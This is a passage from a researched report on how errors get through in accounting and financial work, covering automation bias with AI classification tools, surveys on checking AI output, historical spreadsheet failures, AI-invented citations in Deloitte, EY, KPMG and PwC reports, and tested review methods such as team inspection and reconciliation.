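The software attaches a confidence score to each recommendation. Choi and Xie found that accountants intervened selectively when the score was low, and that experienced accountants did so more. Junior staff were more likely to accept a recommendation even when the software had flagged it as uncertain, and they gained less from using AI. MIT Sloan suggests that experienced accountants may be better at interpreting the scores.

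The accounting records give some support to the recommendation by Wickens and colleagues that aids show when their advice is less certain, at least for people who know enough to act on the warning. They are much less informative about what happens when the software is confident and wrong, because a record can show that an accountant changed a category, but a wrong category that nobody changed looks the same as a right one.

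In an invented example, an accountant receives 1,000 classified transactions, reviews only the 100 with low confidence scores, and corrects 80% of the errors among them.

| Confidence score | Transactions | Wrong at first | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **48** | **24** | **24** |

This is efficient, because the accountant removes half of the errors by reviewing a tenth of the transactions. But three-quarters of the remaining errors are among the 900 transactions that nobody reviewed, so reviewing the other 100 more carefully can't remove them.

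Suppose an update makes the software report high confidence on half of the transactions that used to get low scores, while the software still makes the same mistakes. The accountant reviews the 50 that still get low scores, which contain 15 errors, and corrects 12. The number of uncorrected errors rises from 24 to 36, although the accountant is as careful as before. In the firm's records, the update would look like an improvement, since accountants would intervene less often and probably finish sooner.

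Other checks may not catch these errors. A bank reconciliation compares amounts, so it would miss a delivery charge recorded in the repairs account for the correct amount. Someone would have to notice that repairs looked high, or review a sample of the transactions the software had classified with high confidence.

### A trial with accountants

Choi and Xie also ran a pilot trial, which addresses the problem that firms in the ledger data had chosen to use AI. *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the trial's registration, describes a plan to assign accountants by coin flip, 50 to work with AI and 50 without, on tasks such as categorising transactions and reconciling accounts.

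Participants with AI worked faster and categorised more transactions correctly. Categorisation accuracy is the closest the study comes to measuring errors. However, relying on AI recommendations that departed from the consensus could increase the risk of error. MIT Sloan reports the researchers' concern that accountants tend to follow the AI's suggestions for uncertain transactions even when those suggestions diverge from the consensus.

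Limited evidence suggests that AI reduces errors on average in classifying transactions, even though people accept some of its mistakes. Skitka's cockpit aid had a similar mixed effect. The classification trial was only a pilot, and choosing an account for an invoice is much simpler than deciding whether a sales plan already includes growth.

### Audit firms and restatements

The number of restatements is closer to a count of material errors. A company issues a restatement to correct financial statements it has already published, so both the company and its auditor had missed the error.

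Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, studied whether companies restated their accounts less often when their audit firms invested in AI. They used more than 310,000 résumés from people at the 36 largest audit firms to count each firm's AI specialists. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's recent AI investment, a typical difference between firms, was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of restatement, or about 95 restatements for every 100 that would otherwise be expected. Audit fees were also 0.9% lower.

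The effect is small, but it concerns errors that mattered in real accounts. It may not be entirely due to AI, since audit firms that hire AI specialists may also be investing in other improvements. A fall in restatements could also mean that people found fewer of the errors, although that seems less likely because people outside the audit firm find them too.

The result is weak evidence about complacency towards generative AI. The research appeared before ChatGPT, when auditors mostly used AI as an extra check on figures that somebody else had prepared. Using AI to build the workbook can instead remove a check.

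### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey by researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. They surveyed 1,503 adults who were representative of the US population, about 950 of whom used generative AI at least rarely. Of the 890 usable answers to an open question about checking, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% described checking rarely or never.

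Only 13% said they "always" check. The 75% also includes people who answered "yes", which could mean every time or once a month, and people who check only when something looks wrong. Kelley and colleagues point out that checking only suspicious answers may be a problem if the output contains errors that are hard to spot. For example, an incorrect growth rate of 5% in a sales forecast would rarely look suspicious.

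People's reasons for not checking fit the explanations from attention research and economics fairly well. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks, where an error would do little harm. Others said that checking took too much time or defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. One respondent checked at first but became more trusting after long use, which could reflect either complacency or good judgment.

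Some people checked because they were responsible for the results or didn't want to send a client something wrong. One worked for a company that required it. The survey covered the general public, so the 75% is a poor estimate of how many accountants check their work.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

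The 66% and the 75% in the American survey could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict, because an analyst who checks every other forecast can truthfully say that she checks AI output and that she has relied on it without checking. To judge whether she is complacent, one would have to know which forecasts she did not check and how much depended on them.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 specific examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Kelley and colleagues, summarising the same study, say that workers described checking information against sources but named lack of time as an obstacle.

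This pattern fits the idea that trust leads people to check less. But people may trust AI most on easy tasks, where it is usually right and there is less to think about. The workers also judged their own thinking, and people can misremember what they checked, as Mosier's pilots did.

### How long checking takes

Finance professionals say they spend considerable time checking AI output. In a survey by Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models, 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated material before it went to a client (Randall, 2026, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*). *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster*, from Hebbia, which sells AI to finance firms, found that 59% of respondents manually verified or re-created AI output all or most of the time. About 62% said their firm fully or mostly trusted AI with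 complex tasks, so people can check a tool's output even when their firm trusts it.

Half an hour may be far too little for a workbook, even if it is plenty for a slide. The auditors in Powell's 50-spreadsheet study averaged 3.25 hours per file.

Gaetano (2026) reports in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* that checking reduces the time AI saves. Suppose an analyst would need four hours to build a workbook by hand, and a tool builds it almost instantly. She saves three and a half hours if she checks it for 30 minutes, but only 45 minutes if she checks it for as long as Powell's auditors did. A manager who bought the tool to save time may not want her to do the longer check.

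That comparison is a little unfair, because she should also check a workbook she has built by hand. Randall attributes the time spent checking AI output to a lack of automated verification, but the survey results he reports don't include how long the same people spent checking work before they had AI. Without that figure, the 30 minutes could be more or less than they used to spend.

### Errors that reached clients and boards

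In May 2026, the reporting software company Workiva surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 executives. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 84% of the executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. Yet 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached external audiences or board members.

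Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that the confidence question concerned output in an annual report, and that 45% of executives were "very" confident and 39% "somewhat" confident. It calls this "likely a false confidence". Only 16% of executives weren't confident, so at least 10% must have been confident and also reported an error. But an executive who knows of one error among hundreds of documents can still be right to be somewhat confident in the rest. Executives who are confident in AI without human review may also still have people review a report before publishing it.

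News coverage can easily change the meaning of these survey figures. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that internal audits had detected the mistakes before they reached outsiders or the board. Workiva's own announcement describes errors that had already got through, as does FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

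In September, Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached* (2026) reported that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past 12 months. The headline mentions only clients, but the figure also includes errors that reached internal decision-makers, such as a manager who may then have noticed the problem. According to the announcement, the company surveyed its 75,000 users, but the number who replied isn't given. Macabacus sells tools for catching such errors, and users who had experienced trouble with AI may have been more likely to answer.

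Macabacus also reports that 46% said an error had "probably" landed in a deliverable without anyone catching it. The announcement is ambiguous, but its wording suggests 46% of all respondents, while Randall presents the figure as 46% of the 62%, or about 29% of all respondents. The other 38% of respondents were confident that no error had got through. If the 46% is a share of all respondents, most of the 62% were guessing about errors that nobody had found, and only 16% of respondents had a firmer reason to believe an error had got through, such as having seen one. On Randall's reading, 33% had a firmer reason.

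The survey also found that 43% of analysts and associates had become more confident in their models and presentations because of AI, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Randall worries that this difference could let more errors through. It could equally help to stop them, since senior staff review the work, and reviewers who have doubts probably check more carefully.

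Some surveys have higher figures because they asked about something broader. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* covers another survey. It is probably the survey of 100 chief financial officers, done for the technology company Maximor, that Journal of Accountancy describes in *Agentic AI is handling more finance work*. The accounting firm Schellman surveyed people who work in AI governance.

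| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workiva | An internal audit found AI errors that had reached outsiders or the board | 26% |
| Macabacus | They believed an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker | 62% |
| Schellman, in Accounting Today | Their organisation had an AI incident or near miss in two years | 65% |
| IBM, in Nordqvist | An AI incident reached the board or senior leaders | About 80% |
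| Probably Maximor, in Accounting Today | Their finance team encountered inaccurate or invented AI data | 86% |

The 86% refers to wrong data that finance teams noticed, so it partly reflects successful checking. In the IBM survey, an incident "reaching" the board may only mean that someone reported it there, as a well-run company should. In the Workiva survey, an error reaching the board means the board received wrong information.

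### From survey answers to error rates

These percentages are shares of people, so they are not error rates for documents, formulas or decisions. Someone who handles many documents is likely to encounter an error even if very few contain one. Suppose every respondent in the Macabacus survey knew of every error and handled the same number of AI-assisted documents. If each handled 50 a year, an error rate of 1.9% would be enough for 62% of respondents to have at least one wrong document. At 500 a year, a rate of 0.19% would be enough.

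Respondents can't report errors that nobody noticed, and some of those who were confident that nothing had got through were probably mistaken, like Panko's overconfident students.

The questions also concern only AI errors. If someone had asked the same analysts in 2015 whether a spreadsheet error had reached a client, a large share might well have said yes, given what the field audits had found. A survey with separate questions about errors in hand-built and AI-assisted work would be more useful, although respondents might remember AI mistakes better because they are new, or blame the tool for mistakes that were partly their own.

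Companies with better checks can also look worse. Suppose two companies answer Workiva's question about whether an internal audit has found an AI error that was missed before the work went out. The first company has missed two such errors, and its auditors have a 60% chance of finding each one. The second has missed five, and its auditors have a 10% chance of finding each one. The first company has an 84% chance of answering yes, and the second has a 41% chance. If the second company's audits became as good as the first's, its chance of answering yes would rise to 99%, although its work would be no worse.

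## Reported failures before and after generative AI

Survey respondents can report that an error got through, but they rarely explain how. News reports and official inquiries often include that explanation, and those about spreadsheet errors go back three decades.

### A collection of spreadsheet failures

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group keeps a public list of "horror stories", spreadsheet failures that reached the news. Thorne and Collins started with 101 cases from this list, dating from 1995 to early 2024, and added 28 that the press had reported since then. They dropped a duplicate, two cases in which nobody had confirmed that a spreadsheet was involved, and a few entries that weren't really incidents, including a Babylonian clay tablet with copying mistakes. That left 121 cases. (They say they set aside ten of the 129, which would leave 119, so one of the counts is slightly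 off.)

The researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest broad categories, then went through the cases by hand and revised the categories until they had 12. They put each case in only one category, even if several things had gone wrong.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula or logic | 35 |
| Wrong data entered | 19 |
| Mistake in moving or rearranging data | 17 |
| Hidden data in a shared file | 12 |
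| Poor control over an important spreadsheet | 10 |
| Size limits and automatic conversions | 6 |
| Fraud | 6 |
| Confusing design | 5 |
| Unknown | 5 |
| Wrong or unedited file shared | 3 |
| Broken link | 2 |
| Spreadsheet used in a cyberattack | 1 |
| **Total** | **121** |

The first three rows cover ordinary spreadsheet mistakes, which account for 71 of the cases (59%). In one case, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90% of its GDP. Other researchers later found that a formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet left five countries out of an average. The furniture forecast has the same kind of error when the range for its total stops a line short.

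Another 32 cases belong to categories that don't require a wrong calculation: hidden data, poor control, size limits and conversions, sharing mistakes and the cyberattack. In 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that included a tab listing the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 of its officers and staff. A reviewer could have recalculated every cell without finding an error. The 32 also include the loss of about 16,000 British Covid test results for a week in 2020, which would have made any total based on the incomplete data too low, even if all the formulas were right.

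Harm depended more on how people used a spreadsheet than on the type of error. A £5.2 million arithmetic mistake in 2018 contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already in trouble. Officials in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, made a similar mistake and ended up finding about $330,000 in revenue they hadn't expected.

### Three wrong numbers

In the oldest case, a tax accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund was estimating the year's dividend and left the minus sign off a net capital loss of $1.3 billion. The spreadsheet treated the loss as a gain, which threw the estimate off by $2.6 billion, twice the loss. The fund had to write to its shareholders to withdraw a dividend it had promised.

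In 2012 JPMorgan's traders lost about $6 billion in what became known as the "London Whale" affair. A formula in the model that measured their risk divided by a sum instead of an average. If a price rises from 90 to 110, for example, dividing the change of 20 by the average of the two prices gives 20%, while dividing it by their sum gives 10%. The error therefore made prices seem to move half as much as they did, so the investments looked safer than they were.

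The bank's own inquiry also found that the bank had approved the model under pressure and given it too few resources, and that staff ran it by copying and pasting data by hand. Thorne and Collins had to put the case in a single category and chose formula errors, although it could also have counted as poor control.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced in 2024 that it had lost about $92 million because someone entered a wrong date while calculating the benchmark the fund has to follow. The loss was about 0.006% of the fund's $1.5 trillion, so field auditors who looked for errors of 5% or more would have ignored it.

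### Trusting the accounting system

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The software, supplied by Fujitsu, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the person who ran it usually had to make up the difference.

Bugs in Horizon sometimes produced shortfalls when no money was missing. At Dalmellington in Scotland, the screen froze while a branch operator was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. Each extra press of the "enter" key recorded the same cash again, so Horizon's cash figure for the branch was £24,000 too high. The Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute about 700 branch operators for offences such as theft and false accounting, and some went to prison. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls, and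 in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions.

Reconciling Horizon's balance with the cash in the branch did reveal a difference, but the Post Office assumed that the operator, not the software, had caused it. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and operators had little access to the data that could have provided this evidence.

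The Horizon case fits automation bias better than complacency, because the Post Office gave more weight to the system's figures than to operators' reports of unexplained shortfalls. But some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about bugs, and it is worse for an organisation to keep defending figures it has reason to doubt than to trust a computer too much.

Relying on software can also leave people unable to do the work themselves. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that had for years used software to account for fixed assets (long-lasting items, such as vehicles and machines, whose cost a company spreads over several years). When the firm stopped using the software, its staff found they had lost the skill to do this work, although they had been responsible for it all along. As they came to rely on the software,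 they had paid less attention to what it was doing and whether its results made sense.

This is close to what Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators. The study covers one firm, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also can't show how many errors the staff missed in the meantime.

Organisations can lose knowledge without automation too. In 2026, the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 metres too short. Thorne and Collins explain that the spreadsheet listing the starting barrier positions had always needed an informal correction, which experienced staff knew about. Those staff had left, and nobody had written the correction down.

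### Deloitte's reports for two governments

The best-documented failure involving generative AI is a report that Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had commissioned an independent review of the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. According to Fortune (2025), the report cost $290,000 and included references to research papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media.

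A journalist's query from August 2025, among documents released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, lists some of the errors. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It cited one of them on five pages. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title, in support of a principle of software design. According to the query, Carney was actually arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer who checked only whether Carney had published something in that issue of the journal would have missed these errors.

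Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The client had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. But at the end of the project, staff also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, which produced the errors. All members of the team had received training on the importance of checking AI output against its sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

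Formatting citations seems clerical, so someone could easily check the result only for commas and italics. The instruction to "complete" the citations may have caused the errors by leading the AI to fill in details it didn't have.

The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations without telling it that AI was the cause. It demanded back the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations. When it described its corrections to the department, it mentioned a new disclosure of the code-analysis tool but no disclosure of the tools that had handled the citations. Accounting Times named the code-analysis tool, so readers could easily have wrongly blamed it for the citation errors.

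Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a comprehensive review before the firm delivered the corrected report in September 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published further corrections to that version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

In November 2025, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed similar problems in a plan that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province paid almost C$1.6 million for the plan, which was meant to guide how it hires health workers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report for a Canadian* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the plan's cost-effectiveness analyses drew on invented papers. One citation credited a nonexistent paper to Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing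 professor, and six other people, only three of whom she had worked with. CTV News describes another invented article, which supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally and overseas.

Deloitte Canada stated that it had not used AI to write the plan, only to support "a small number of research citations". It promised to correct those citations and stood by its recommendations. Tomblin Murphy suspected that the firm had used AI much more heavily, but that is an outsider's inference. According to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*, the provincial accounting regulator opened an investigation, which might have settled the question. FIPA reports that the regulator later decided not to investigate.

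Deloitte defended its reports in both countries by saying that the false citations did not affect its conclusions. That could be true if staff reached the conclusions first and added the citations afterwards. But then the citations were never the evidence for the conclusions, which might concern a client who had paid for evidence-based advice.

### Reports by EY, KPMG and PwC

In 2026, GPTZero's investigation series *Chasing the Hallucinations* questioned reports from the other three Big Four accounting firms. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, so it benefits from finding them. Others can easily verify much of what it found, but its conclusions about how the errors arose are less certain.

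The first investigation concerned an EY Canada report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that GPTZero judged 16 of its 27 references to be hallucinated, and that EY removed the report from its website. The report's summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and claimed that 30% to 50% of them went unused, but a later page gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion.

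One of the false references was to a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. GPTZero found the same reference in a blog post from six months earlier, so EY's report may have copied it from there. The evidence is weaker for at least one other reference, which GPTZero called hallucinated because its link was dead, while allowing that the article might once have existed. The definition of hallucinated references that GPTZero published with its next investigation excludes dead links.

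That investigation was of a KPMG report about companies that use AI agents. GPTZero judged only five of its 45 references to be accurate. It called 16 hallucinated, was unsure about 12, and found the other 12 too vague to match with a source. But its definition of a hallucination includes a reference to a real document with a wrong title and author, and several of those documents did support what KPMG had written. For the 33 references that it could match, GPTZero also judged whether the source supported the claim. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this result:

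| Verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but accurate references supported the claims no better than hallucinated ones. One of the five accurate references was to an article about how the Swiss bank UBS uses Microsoft's AI, but the article didn't describe the AI agents that KPMG had written about. Another source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, used "agents" to mean people. Checking only that every source exists would therefore have left many of the false claims in the report.

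The organisations themselves provided the strongest evidence. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, reports that UBS, Transport for London, the Swiss national railway and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that they disputed KPMG's account of their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI research tool and that nobody checked the output. This is plausible, because most of the references contain the same kinds of mistake, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed.

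The third investigation covered four reports by PwC Middle East. Only four of their citations met GPTZero's definition of a fake, but the reports' claims had more serious problems. One report promotes "Citizen Pulse", a method for collecting and analysing feedback from the public, and states that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. None of the sources it cites supports this. PwC's Australian firm ran surveys under that name between 2018 and 2023, but they don't appear to be connected to the method in the report.

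Another of the PwC reports puts the number of electric vehicle charging points in China at 13 million. The International Energy Agency publication it cites lists 3.58 million public ones. GPTZero thinks 13 million is the number of electric cars sold in China and attributes the mix-up to AI, but an analyst could also have made this mistake by reading the wrong label on a chart.

Umesh (2026) reports in *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's research. PwC Middle East told the newspaper that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder. One web address in the reports contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, which is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find a source but can't show who or what wrote the text. For that, GPTZero relies on its own detector, which gave an 84% chance that the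 "Citizen Pulse" report was entirely AI-generated.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

Most of the older failures began with real data or a real calculation that someone got wrong. In many of the AI cases, the source or the event had never existed. Different checks work for each:

| Failure | What was wrong | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Missing minus sign | Compare the figure with the fund's accounts, including its sign |
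| JPMorgan | Wrong formula | Have someone who knows the method read the formula |
| Norway's fund | Wrong date | Have a second person recalculate the benchmark |
| Horizon | False shortfalls | Trace the transactions and consider that the software may be wrong |
| Deloitte | Invented sources | Look up every source |
| EY | Contradictory values for loyalty points | Compare the figures within the report |
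| KPMG | False claims about real organisations | Read the sources or ask the organisations |
| PwC | Wrong number of charging points | Find the number in the source |

The three spreadsheet errors were quite hard to see. A loss without its minus sign, a formula that divides by a sum and a date that is slightly off all produce believable numbers. JPMorgan couldn't have used a reconciliation, because there is no outside record of how risky an investment is. An invented book also looks believable, but it is much easier to expose, since anyone can check a library catalogue to see whether it exists. Looking up 45 references at five minutes each would take less than four hours, although reading them properly would take much longer.

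Ghani, an accounting manager writing in a magazine for accountants, argues that nobody checked because firms had designed their reviews to catch human errors, such as misjudgements and wrong calculations, and because automation bias led reviewers to trust the AI's output. The first reason is convincing for the invented sources. People who write reports often misquote books but seldom make them up, so a reviewer of human work could reasonably concentrate on the argument and not check that each book existed. An editor who kept that habit after the author began to use AI would miss invented books, even while being as careful as before.

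But a review for human errors should have caught some of the other mistakes. As Ghani points out, analysing EY's figures would have exposed the two incompatible uses of $200 billion. Such a review should also have caught PwC's error about charging points, since people were copying wrong numbers from sources long before AI.

Automation bias is harder to confirm as the explanation. Deloitte, in the Australian case, is the only firm that has publicly described its review, and it did not explain how thorough the review was. The reviewers may have trusted the AI, run out of time, or not known that a colleague had used it. If they did not know, they were relying on the colleague, and the remedy would be to tell reviewers which parts of a report involved AI.

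The contrast between the two groups also exaggerates what AI has changed, because the older failures happened in spreadsheets and the newer ones in written reports. Invented footnotes, for example, can appear in a report but not in a spreadsheet of sales figures. To find out whether AI has changed the kinds of error people make, researchers would have to compare reports with earlier reports and spreadsheets with earlier spreadsheets. Thorne and Collins expect AI-made formulas to cause public failures as well, but none of these five cases involves one.

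### Why the cases cannot show a rate or a trend

Reported cases can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets or consulting reports people produced over the same period without a public failure. The collection of 121 cases covers 31 years, or about four a year, while a single field audit of 50 spreadsheets found 483 errors. Thorne and Collins describe their cases as mostly severe and probably only a small part of the problem. Companies usually correct their mistakes privately if they can, but a public body that has overpaid its staff is less likely to be able to keep it quiet.

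The collection has 27 cases from 2015 to 2019 and 42 from 2020 to 2026, but the second period is two years longer and includes most of the cases that Thorne and Collins added themselves. They report that hidden data shows the clearest rise, with eight of its 12 cases since 2020, though they added four of those eight. The rise may be real, but some of it probably reflects a more thorough search.

The number of known AI failures depends on who is looking for them. GPTZero built an automated system to scan the public reports of large consulting firms and chose to release its findings one report at a time. Suppose these firms publish 1,000 reports a year, and 2% contain an invented source. Journalists who check 50 reports in the first year will find about one. A company that uses software to check all 1,000 in the second year could find about 20. Anyone who counted news stories would conclude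 that the problem had become 20 times as common, although the rate had not changed.

GPTZero's findings about the cause of false citations have a related weakness. In its investigation of PwC, GPTZero reports that false citations tend to appear in reports with high scores on its AI detector. However, it chose the reports it examined because its software had flagged them. To establish the pattern, it would also need to publish the scores of reports with accurate citations.

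Anyone can look up a false reference in a public report, but a wrong formula in a workbook usually stays inside the firm or with its client. The scarcity of public failures caused by AI-made formulas is therefore weak evidence that such formulas are safe. Their errors may also go unnoticed for years. An error in a spreadsheet for the ventilation of a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, and correcting the building cost £16 million. A similar mistake made with an AI tool in 2025 might not become public until 2033.

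Researchers can avoid most of these problems by counting errors in a large set of documents, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers. Zhao and colleagues, who conducted the audit, estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations, and that most of the increase came after AI language models became widespread. That number equals about 0.13% of all the references audited, but the rate for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covered earlier years.

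That is good evidence of a trend in research papers, but the rate may differ in consulting reports, which have different authors, deadlines and reviewers. A similar audit of consulting reports would have to select them before anyone knew which contained errors, and include some from before 2022 to find out how often people got their references wrong without ChatGPT.

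## Tested ways to get more errors caught

People usually check a spreadsheet by looking it over to see whether the numbers seem reasonable. According to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, there is no evidence that this substantially reduces errors, or even that it catches the most serious ones. Researchers have tested several alternatives, and most of the effective ones take much longer.

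### Several inspectors instead of one

Spreadsheet researchers have adapted a code inspection method that Fagan, who worked at IBM, published in 1976. As Panko describes it, a team of three to eight people first goes through a section of the program line by line, so that everyone understands what each part is for. The inspectors then look for errors alone, for no more than about an hour and at no more than about 100 lines an hour. Afterwards the team decides which suspected errors are real and how serious they are, but leaves others to fix them.

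Inspectors find more errors when their speed is limited and they work in teams. Panko and Ordway cite a study in which inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6% at 200 lines an hour. A single inspector typically finds 20% to 40% of the errors in a program, while a team finds 60% to 80%.

In Panko's 1999 experiment, students working alone found 63% of the errors seeded in a spreadsheet. They then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83%. No group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found, so the whole gain came from combining the members' findings. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reported almost the same figure without any meetings. The researchers calculated that combining the results of any three students who had worked alone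 would have corrected 81% of the errors on average.

If three inspectors each had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, together they would find 1 − 0.37^3, or 95%, of the errors. They find fewer because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each inspector finds 95% of the easy errors and 31% of the hard ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. One inspector then finds 63% of all errors and three find 84%, close to the real result. A fourth would raise this only to 89%. Someone with different knowledge, such as a sales manager, might add more than another analyst.

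Panko's inspectors searched separately and had nothing else to do, unlike the co-pilots in Skitka's cockpit experiment, whose presence made no difference.

The main drawback of inspection is the time it takes. The students took about 45 minutes to inspect roughly 20 unique formulas. At that speed, a model with 2,182 unique formulas, the average among those Mercer audited, would take one inspector 82 hours and a team of three a combined 245 hours. Panko expects proper testing to take 20% to 40% of the effort of developing a spreadsheet. When researchers asked developers whether they spent that much, the developers typically said it would be crazy.

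An easier method is to wait before rechecking one's work. In a proofreading study that Panko and Ordway cite, people who reread their work after 20 minutes found 59% of their own errors and 76% of other people's. After two weeks, they found 83% of their own, more than the 68% that other readers found. The same may be true of spreadsheets, but an analyst can't wait two weeks during a month-end close. The delay may also help less with a generated workbook, because the analyst never knew what each formula was meant to do.

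### Building the spreadsheet together

*Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (Panko and Halverson, 1996) tested whether people make fewer errors when they build spreadsheets in groups. The 132 business students in the study built an income statement alone, in pairs or in groups of four.

| Group size | Cells with errors | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.6% | 79% |
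| Two | 3.8% | 78% |
| Four | 1.9% | 64% |

The improvement for pairs could be due to chance. Groups were very good at avoiding omissions, which inspectors rarely find. They were less good at preventing slips, which take only a moment, because the others were often looking elsewhere while one person typed. So it may make sense to decide as a group what a model should contain, then have people inspect the formulas separately.

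*An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* (Panko and Halverson, 2001), a later study, found that groups of three made 78% fewer errors than people working alone. The groups that worked together most smoothly and had the most satisfied members were more likely to make errors than the other groups.

### Comparing the result with an independent figure

Reconciliation is much quicker than inspection, but it requires a figure from another source to compare against. Software testers call a source of correct answers an "oracle". *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* argues that spreadsheets seldom have one, because most of their calculations go well beyond anything people had done by hand.

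A firm can get an independent figure to check against by having two people build the same model separately. Suppose each has a 38% chance of making an error, as the students with the wall task did. If their errors are independent, both models will be wrong 14% of the time. Even then, comparing the totals will reveal a problem unless both are wrong by the same amount. Building the model twice doubles the cost. An AI tool could produce the second version almost for free, but two versions from the same tool and instructions might share an error, such as adding growth to a sales plan that already includes it.

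When someone changes a spreadsheet, they can check the new version against the old one. The analyst records the results for a few sets of inputs before the change, runs the same inputs afterwards, and investigates any figure that changed but shouldn't have. This could expose a formula that broke when somebody sorted a table, or a cell that an AI tool altered without being asked, but it can't show that the original was right.

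Comparing a total with a ledger figure is useless if both come from the same source. Panko and Ordway describe how John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst, hid losses that reached $691 million. Staff were supposed to calculate the risk of his trades from independent data, but he persuaded them to use data from his own computer. That was fraud, but an honest analyst would have a similar problem if an AI tool supplied both the total and the ledger figure.

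### Spreadsheet controls after Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and an outside auditor to examine that assessment. Managers can't call the controls effective if even one weakness creates more than a remote chance that a material error will get through.

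Companies use spreadsheets in financial reporting, so they had to control those too. In 2004 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (now PwC) published a list of suitable controls. It told companies to make an inventory of the relevant spreadsheets, rate the risk of each, and then apply controls such as these:

- approval and testing of every change
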